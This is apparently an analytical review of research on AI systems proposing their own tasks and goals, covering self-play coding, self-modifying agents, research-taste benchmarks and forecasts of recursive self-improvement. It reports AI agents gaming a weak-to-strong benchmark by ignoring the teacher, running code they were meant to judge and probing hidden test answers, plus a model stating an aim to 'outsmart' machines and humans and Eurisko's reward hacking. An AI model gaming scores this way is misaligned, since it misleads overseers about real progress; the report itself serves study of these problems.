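The training raised one 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on questions from people. Mathematics improved most, by 15.2 points, although the exercises were all about code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter version to 13.2 for a 14-billion one. A model from the Llama family gained only 3.2 points. It also occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim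 to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

Learning to propose better exercises contributed little. In a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve exercises, and relied on ordinary prompting to have it propose them. The average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both skills were trained. It was lower still, at 43.8, when the model wrote exercises without seeing earlier ones, possibly because they became less varied. So a plentiful and varied supply of checkable exercises seems to have mattered more than training the model to propose them.

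### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system improves a coding agent, a language model together with the code that gives it tools and organises its work. Because the agent improves itself by editing this code, getting better at programming should also make it better at improving itself.

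In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive, favoring high scorers with few offspring. The chosen agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature for itself and adds it. The system then tests the new version on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Low scorers also have some chance of being chosen, in case they lead to better agents later.

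After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents' changes included better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs. The system did worse when it always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive, or when the original agent made all the changes.

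The language model's weights never changed, so the gains came from the code around it. The agents couldn't alter the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They set their own tasks by proposing features to add, but every task was a subproblem of the assigned goal of scoring well on the benchmark.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. If agent A passes 60 of 100 tests but its two offspring pass 45 and 48, while agent B passes 50 and its offspring pass 62 and 65, the system is more likely to build on B, because B's family averages 59% and A's averages 51%. This is a practical way to credit stepping stones, but it works only once an agent has descendants. Another system,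 Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

All of these still relied on a fixed standard of success. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges evolve as well. One AI judge scores every agent for a period while the system develops rival judges. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human grades or past decisions to accept or reject a piece of code. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old judge, because they don't measure the same thing as the new judge's scores.

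On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, a search that included an evolving code reviewer produced a coding agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that passed 82.1% of unseen tasks. Without the reviewer, the search produced an agent that passed 75.0%, and the model in a standard setup passed 68.8%. The search still used the benchmark's own tests, so the reviewer supplemented a fixed checker rather than replacing it.

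There are no such tests for writing scientific papers. The AI reviewers in this experiment learned from real decisions to accept or reject papers, but they could be too lenient towards papers written by AI. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected papers accepted by a reviewer that had since been replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A separate panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the resulting system's papers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline.

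They also tried changing the tasks. Their system designed rewards for training a four-legged robot to walk, while an obstacle that grew over time made walking harder. The final test was whether the same rewards could teach the robot to jump. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it. This resembles what happened with POET's stumps, but ten searches are weak evidence. If the obstacle made no difference, both failures would occur in the group without it about 22% of the time.

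### Whether further progress needs open-endedness

Many of the people behind these systems see open-endedness as more than a useful training method. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley presents it as a grand challenge for computer science that hardly anyone has heard of. One argument for it is that useful tasks will run out, since good problems for RLVR take experts a lot of work to write. Zhao and colleagues add that a system more intelligent than people might learn little from the tasks people give it.

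Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that the path of stepping stones from current machine learning to general intelligence may be too long and strange for anyone to plan. Natural evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, kept generating new challenges along with new solutions. They also argue that endless practice at one fixed task, such as winning at Go, would never produce a system that writes poetry and invents mathematics.

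Cao and Yang cite a more formal result by Avestimehr and colleagues about systems that retrain on their own output. If retraining never makes a previously impossible output possible, the system can't discover anything outside its original range. This is true almost by definition and hard to apply to language models, because they give nearly every text some tiny probability.

These arguments make open-endedness look valuable, but they don't establish that AI systems need to supply it themselves. Evolution shows that an open-ended process can produce intelligence, but it took more than a billion years, and a more directed process might also work. The systems that settled famous conjectures in 2026 worked on assigned goals, so the lack of self-set goals hasn't stopped progress yet. People also keep inventing new benchmarks and training environments, so AI development as a whole may be open-ended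 even if no single system is. The argument about running out of tasks then becomes partly about the cost of creating new ones, and Absolute Zero suggests that models can do some of that work.

### The vocabulary gap

Cao and Yang think more tasks wouldn't be enough, because a system also needs new concepts in which to state them. They call this the vocabulary gap, and it comes before the verifier gap, since a system has to invent a concept before anyone can judge it. POET, for example, describes every course with a few numbers for gaps, stumps, steps and roughness, and has no way to add another kind of obstacle to that list.

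They ask whether a model that had never encountered mathematics would come up with the concept of number, and use it again later, if it were shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say no current system does this. They do acknowledge some limited successes, such as DreamCoder, which finds code fragments that recur in its solutions and saves them as functions for later use. However, DreamCoder works only on tasks that people chose.

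The example would be hard to test experimentally, since a useful language model learns from text that is full of numbers. The claim has this problem in general, because a model that has read most of what people have written will usually have some precursor for any concept it proposes, as human mathematicians do. Whether a concept counts as new or as a recombination may depend on how finely someone divides up the old ones.

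There is also a flaw in the formal version of their two-part test for a worthwhile concept. The part about savings requires

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f),

where L(π) is the length of the concept's description, and L(f) and L′(f) are the lengths of the shortest solutions that a limited search finds for task f without and with the concept. If the search finds no solution, the length is infinite. But the other part of the test applies only if some tasks were unsolvable before, so the right-hand side is already infinite. Even an absurdly long-winded concept then passes if it makes every task solvable, and a very useful one fails if a single task remains out of reach. It would be easy to repair this by measuring savings only on tasks that were solvable all along.

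### Fixed checkers and borrowed taste

A sceptic could object that none of these systems really chooses its own goals, because each relies on a checker that people specified or on taste that a model learned from human text.

| System | What generates tasks | What decides which to keep | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Random changes to networks | Distance from earlier stopping places | The maze and the measure of distance |
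| POET | Random changes to courses | A range of scores, then novelty | The obstacle types and scoring rule |
| OMNI | A fixed list, or GPT-4 | Learning progress and a language model | The simulated world, and the text behind the model's taste |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Python, with a reward based on solve rate | The three exercise types and the reward |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent, from its test records | Whether the new agent works and how it scores | The benchmark and the selection rule |
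| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agent, from its test records | Tests and evolving AI judges | The examples that decide which judge takes over |

The objection accurately describes all six systems. Cao and Yang count the Red Queen machine as a partial exception because its judges change, but people supplied the examples used to decide which judge is better.

It is less clear that a fixed checker limits what a system can discover. Natural selection keeps whatever survives and reproduces, and that simple rule has been enough to produce an enormous variety of living things. POET's range of acceptable scores could in principle have admitted new kinds of courses forever, but its narrow list of obstacles limited the courses more.

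Removing the fixed standard can also make things worse. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for deciding what was worth pursuing. Some rules received credit they hadn't earned, which is reward hacking inside a system that controls its own reward. The Red Queen machine uses fixed examples largely to prevent this kind of drift.

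Eurisko's predecessor, the Automated Mathematician, seemed to invent mathematical concepts by making random changes to small programs. Some of this apparent creativity came from its designer's choice of programming language. Lenat later concluded that the method had worked largely because random changes to programs in that language often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

Learning what is interesting from human writing doesn't obviously disqualify a model from setting its own goals, since people also learn this from books and colleagues. It is harder to know whether a model can still judge ideas unlike anything in its training text. OMNI's experiments didn't test this, because their tasks were everyday ones that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had surely read about. Independent goal-setting therefore hasn't been demonstrated, but a model's reliance on human taste is a much weaker reason to think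 it can't be.

### Exercises for the system and goals for other people

POET and Absolute Zero pose new problems that nobody assigned, which puts them on the third of the four levels of goal-proposing. But a task can be new and useful to the system that sets it without mattering to anyone else. One of Absolute Zero's exercises, finding a list of numbers that makes a short program return 1, gave the solver useful practice but produced a list that nobody needed.

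Absolute Zero's reward would often be a bad guide to what people want. It would give a proposer nothing for posing the Riemann hypothesis as long as every attempt to prove it failed, and more for an arbitrary puzzle that the solver got right a quarter of the time. An exercise also stops earning the proposer a reward once the solver has mastered it, whereas a useful goal is often worth the most after someone has achieved it, because other people can then build on the result.

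The proposer's reward isn't a reliable measure of how useful a task is for training. For example, a program might scramble its input beyond recognition and accept only one of four possible inputs. A solver that guesses will be right 25% of the time, which is almost exactly the solve rate that earns the proposer the most with eight attempts, but the solver learns nothing from guessing. A better measure would be how much the solver improves after practising, but that takes much more computation to estimate than a solve rate.

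Sometimes the two kinds of value coincide. Zhang and colleagues found that the features their coding agents had added also helped with other language models and benchmarks. Their original benchmark was already based on work that people want done, so other programmers could plausibly use a better editing tool. The Red Queen machine's papers are a less certain case. A panel that learned from human decisions can recognise papers that resemble accepted ones, but this is weak evidence that anyone needed to know the answers in them.

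## Choosing what to try next in AI research

AI researchers usually have more ideas than computing time to test them, so it matters which ideas they try first. Research taste is skill at judging, before the results are in, which questions, ideas or experiments are worth pursuing. Several groups have tested whether language models have it, mostly on questions about AI, where an experiment may take only a few hours. In some tests the model only chooses the next experiment on a fixed problem, while in others it decides what to study.

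### Nine agents working on one score

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The goal is to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, many of which are wrong, and have it end up much better than the weaker model. The problem stands in for a future in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

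The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Let W be the weak teacher's performance, C the performance the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and S its performance after it learns from the teacher. The score, called "performance gap recovered" or PGR, is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, for example, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

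Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of work in total and at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and these two were tuning existing methods rather than looking for new ones.

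The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. One idea, which scored 0.75, was to train only on the half of the examples where the teacher's answer best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Wen and colleagues found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, though they thought people might not have considered a few of them. They had expected some of the successful directions to fail.

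Anthropic suggests that agents with little research taste might "brute force" their way to good findings by running many cheap experiments. This is plausible for a problem where each training run took less than two hours and was scored automatically. But people supplied some of the variety that a broad search needs by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their final score was almost three times the human score instead of more than four times.

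Of the four levels of goal-proposing, the agents chose the steps and, to some extent, the subproblems, while people chose the problem and the score. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which made it unusually well suited to automation.

### Cheating, and results on other models

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as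 ten over hundreds of hours, because the agents otherwise used their submissions more carefully.

The researchers disqualified the entries that cheated, then tested whether the remaining methods worked on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but in the full report it is one that had scored 0.78, so the trial may be weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial poorly, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the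 particular models and data they were developed on.

A larger experiment from August 2026 had better results. Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. On deception it closed 85% on average, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

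These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had practised on. Claude Sonnet 5 also closed 65% of the gap in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, close to the 72% that the released model achieved, so the disappointing trial on Sonnet 4 doesn't seem to reflect a general limit. But Claude mostly refined published methods, and 98% of its proposals for sycophancy used the same known technique. The results are strong evidence that models can choose good steps toward a measured goal, but they provide little evidence that models can find new directions.

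### Next steps by models and by researchers

Small decisions about what to try next take up much of a researcher's day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares models with the company's own staff on these decisions in three stages.

1. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took a detour that led the session off course for a while.
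2. Various Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The comparisons cover 129 moments, so each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

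Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, so the model's 51% win rate does not show parity with researchers. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally skilled, each independently picks a good step 70% of the time, and the judge splits ties evenly. When the researcher has picked a bad step, the model wins the 70% of cases where it picks a good one and half of the other 30%, for a total of 85%. When the researcher has picked a good step, the model wins only half of the 70% of cases where it also picks a good one, or 35%.

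Anthropic also ran this second kind of test but reports the result only in a footnote. In 127 cases where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

| Researcher's actual step | Wins for an equally skilled model in the example | Wins in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 85% | 64% (Mythos Preview) |
| Strong | 35% | About 20% (models in general) |

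The middle column assumes independence. If a model and a researcher find the same moments difficult, both figures in that column move closer to 50%. But the two figures for equally skilled competitors still average 50% when weighted by how often each kind of moment occurs. The models' win rates of 64% and 20% would average 50% only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' steps were poor. That seems unlikely for professional researchers, so the models were probably still behind them on ordinary decisions.

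Both results are harder to interpret because the judge had information about where the researcher's step led but could only estimate where the model's would have led. This probably helped the models when the researcher had gone wrong and hurt them when the researcher had done well. Anthropic acknowledges that the main test isn't a like-for-like comparison and presents it mainly as a way to track models over time. The test is more useful for tracking because every model was tested on the same moments.

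### Choosing experiments under a budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) lets models carry out their choices, so it doesn't need a judge. The benchmark has eight automatically scored problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does all the programming. Human experts worked with the same coding agent, so the test separates choosing experiments from implementing them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

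Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the human standard. They then compared how much computing time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So it chose experiments more efficiently than the best of a few experts, though the size of its lead is quite uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1 was next at about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, which would mean no advantage. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models therefore seem to be improving much faster at reaching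 a given result quickly than at reaching a better result.

This is the strongest evidence so far that models can match experts at choosing the next step. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, but TasteVal doesn't test that. They designed the tasks to be easy to check and give quick feedback, so the results may overstate how well models would do on slower or vaguer problems.

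### Agreement with experts

Many research proposals can't be scored automatically, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

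At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, including pairs that answered different questions. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

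Models chose the researchers' preferred proposal between 41% and 60% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it was only narrowly above chance, given a margin of error of about ten points on each model's result. Some errors had little to do with taste. Reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points.

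Discussion, which the models didn't have, raised the human score, as did removing the pairs on which researchers were less certain. A model that scores 60% therefore predicts these researchers' considered opinions less well than their colleagues do, but it may not do worse than one researcher working alone.

Agreement also can't establish who is right. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better of two proposals with probability q. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

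q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 77% is consistent with q being about 0.87 or about 0.13. Experts are presumably right more often than wrong, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show it. They may also make the same mistakes. If most of them overrate a fashionable technique, they will agree with each other and be wrong, and a model with better judgement will lose points for disagreeing.

Nobody carried out the proposals in the 92 pairs to see which worked. Of the four levels, TASTE is closest to posing new problems, but it tests only whether a model can choose between proposals, not whether it can come up with a good one.

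### Predicting the later literature

Another approach is to look at what other researchers later did. An early test, TastyBench, took 38 papers from the start of 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly at predicting the ranking from a summary of each paper's main idea. But the test had no human participants for comparison, and papers can gather citations because of good timing or a famous laboratory, which a summary wouldn't reveal.

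*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six newer models the research literature as of 2025, asked them to write proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the papers researchers cited, but only 18% at matching the researchers' ideas. They took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely came up with the same concrete plans.

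This test does require models to come up with ideas, but it has the same weakness as measuring agreement with experts. A proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 might be bad, or it might be a good one everyone missed, as mathematicians at first missed the value of Galois's work.

Predicting measured results avoids this problem. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public benchmark leaderboards and trained small models to predict which idea in each pair had scored higher. The correct answer is a measurement rather than an opinion, so developers can use it for training. But this method only covers ideas that aim at an existing benchmark, where someone has already decided what counts as an improvement.

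### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The most direct way to test an idea is to carry it out. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, experts rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study. Each was randomly assigned an idea on a topic they preferred, without knowing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

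The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 19 human and 24 model ideas, that lead could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that the model's apparent advantage disappeared once people could see results.

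The study also casts doubt on tests that rely on experts reading proposals. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly related. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated somewhat less exciting afterwards. Reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that earlier reviewers had overlooked. So a model that agreed perfectly with experts about proposals might still be poor at picking ones that work.

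Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. People also chose the seven broad topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy, but the model proposed its own questions within them. That places its ideas on the third level, posing new problems.

### Agents with a week and an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whole research projects. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional money for computing to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

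The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with directions similar to the original authors'. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented those as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Each finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

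The agents struggled despite frequent criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

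Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and some of the agents' work so that others can judge. Models have also improved since. The contrast with TasteVal is still informative, because the model there received an automatic score after each experiment that showed whether it was getting closer. People also assigned the question in this study, but the agents had to decide what evidence would answer it and when to start again. These decisions are part of choosing subproblems, the second level, and the agents had no checker to show whether they had chosen well.

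A few AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Such cases are hard to interpret unless developers report every submission. If each paper had a 15% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. Reviewing is also quite random. When one leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

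### Agents that choose their own questions

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom, with no suggested direction or hypothesis. Six recent models each read seven newly published papers about language models and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. Before any experiment ran, the agents ranked their five experiments and predicted the results. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged them.

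The auditors and the AI judges of novelty rated 194 of the 415 experiments, or 47%, as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. About two-thirds of the 415 built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a direction that it only hinted at. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the less obvious experiments.

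The agents were worse at choosing among their own ideas. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the first experiment the agent wrote down worked about as well. Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. They also tended to choose the same experiments as each other. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of an argument in the appendix, both alone and in teams. The weak-to-strong agents converged in a similar way when nobody gave them different starting points.

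These results are the best evidence here of models posing new problems, the third level, though people chose the papers used as prompts. Only models judged quality, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested, so the figures depend partly on the taste that the study set out to measure. The study had no human comparison. None of these tests requires a model to come up with a new concept, the fourth level.

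Poor ranking doesn't matter much when experiments are this cheap. For an agent working alone, proposing and running all five cost about $15 on average, so a laboratory could run every one and keep whatever worked. Poor ranking would matter much more if each experiment were a training run lasting months. Kanke therefore suggests giving agents and human researchers the same limited budget to divide among their own ideas, and letting them change their plans after the first results. For now, laboratories seem to leave such decisions to people. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

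## What forecasters infer from progress on checkable goals

Forecasters disagree about how long people will keep setting the research agendas at the leading AI companies, and about how much this will slow AI progress. This matters because AI research produces better AI systems, which can then do more of the research. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, and if it is strong enough, several years of progress could happen in one year.

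### Clark's case that AI research is mostly engineering

In May 2026, before most of that year's mathematics results, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a forecast in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter about AI research. Clark (2026) estimated a 30% chance that a leading model would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

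He argues that most progress in AI comes from a routine cycle in which researchers take a working system, increase its data or computing power, fix what breaks and then increase the scale again. New ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. So even uncreative AI systems could advance the field, though more slowly than creative ones.

Clark's evidence that models can do the routine part comes mostly from benchmarks.

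| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

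A person would need four to eight hours to make that last program four times faster. The models were weaker at improving other language models through further training. The versions they produced scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for those made by human researchers.

All of these tasks have a fixed goal and a score. Progress on them is good evidence that AI can do much of the engineering, but it doesn't show whether AI could decide what to build. Clark thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas, and he saw it as a slightly bad sign that people still cite a surprising Go move from 2016 as the best example of machine creativity. Because of this doubt, he expected automation by 2028 rather than 2027.

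The mathematics results seem to have made Clark more confident. In May he could cite an attempt at about 700 Erdős problems that produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians found interesting. By October he was telling a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity, a period in which AI makes progress too fast for people to keep up, had begun (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). His examples included the Navier–Stokes and Jacobian results.

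### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

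Patel accepts that AI has done best at the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI can evidently do a great deal without these abilities, since it solved a Millennium Prize problem.

He then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want answers mostly for the understanding they bring, but AI companies mainly want more efficient training and more capable models, and they will use a method that works even if no theory explains it. Patient trial and error on well-defined problems would therefore be much more useful to them than to mathematicians.

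If this is right, Patel can predict automated AI research without the transfer claim. He needs only the reach claim, that AI will keep succeeding wherever there is a checker, and the premise that AI research has good checkers. Automated research could later build better systems that are skilled at proposing goals.

Patel's main historical example is the transformer. Researchers published it in 2017, but Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because they already knew its most important component. Patel takes this as a sign that AI researchers have missed many combinations of known ideas, the kind of thing AI has been so good at finding in mathematics. The transformer was first built to improve translation programs, and many capable people already had its parts and a quick way to score such programs. Less encouragingly,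 they still took two years to try the right combination, which is easy to pick out in hindsight.

### Whether AI research has good checkers

Cindy Wu, whose reply Patel discussed on his podcast, objected that someone has to define a metric before an AI system can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't game.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that AI research already has such measures. One is a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Others could be how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The last test would make discovering a new concept a checkable goal, but only because people already know the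 answer.

He also argues that improvements found on narrow tasks tend to spread. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it was also good at generating text and images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. So a laboratory can test a new learning method on tasks that are easy to score and reasonably hope that it helps elsewhere.

Patel paid for a study of how training on text improved between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data contributed more than better model designs, and that the main advances were in filtering text and producing artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other subjects, and they can score a filter by training a small model on the text it keeps.

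This is a fairly good answer for training on text. Wu's objection is stronger for later stages of training, where a developer may want a model to give good legal advice and has to find a way to score the advice. Patel's comparison with mathematics also leaves out the time and money that checking takes. A computer can check a short proof in seconds, but checking an idea about training requires training a model. Laboratories use small models to save money, and what works on a small model may not work on a large one. Claude's methods have had mixed results so far when Anthropic tried them on other models.

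### A formula for the bottleneck

Suppose AI speeds up only part of the research. If that part originally took a share a of the total time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80 days of a 100-day project 50 times faster, that work takes 1.6 days. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. If AI can speed up 95 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project takes 6.9 days, which is about 14.5 times faster.

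Making the AI faster would hardly help in either case, because even if its part took no time, the speed-ups could not exceed 5 and 20. The disagreement is therefore mostly about a. Clark's account of AI research implies that a is large. Someone who thinks researchers spend 80% of their time working out what to try would set a at 0.2, and a 50-fold speed-up of the other 20% would then make research only 1.24 times faster.

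In November METR published some evidence about the overall speed-up at one company, Anthropic, after three months of research there. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

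The formula can produce 1.7 in very different ways. AI might make 42% of the work 50 times faster, or 62% of it 3 times faster. Even faster AI could raise the figure to only 1.72 in the first case, but to 2.6 in the second. To exceed those limits, AI would have to take on new kinds of work.

AI seems to be taking on a growing share of the work. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If Claude had sped up only that 26%, the total speed-up could not have exceeded 1.35. So if the estimate of 1.7 is about right, much of the gain probably came from Claude helping with work that people still led, or from further automation after August.

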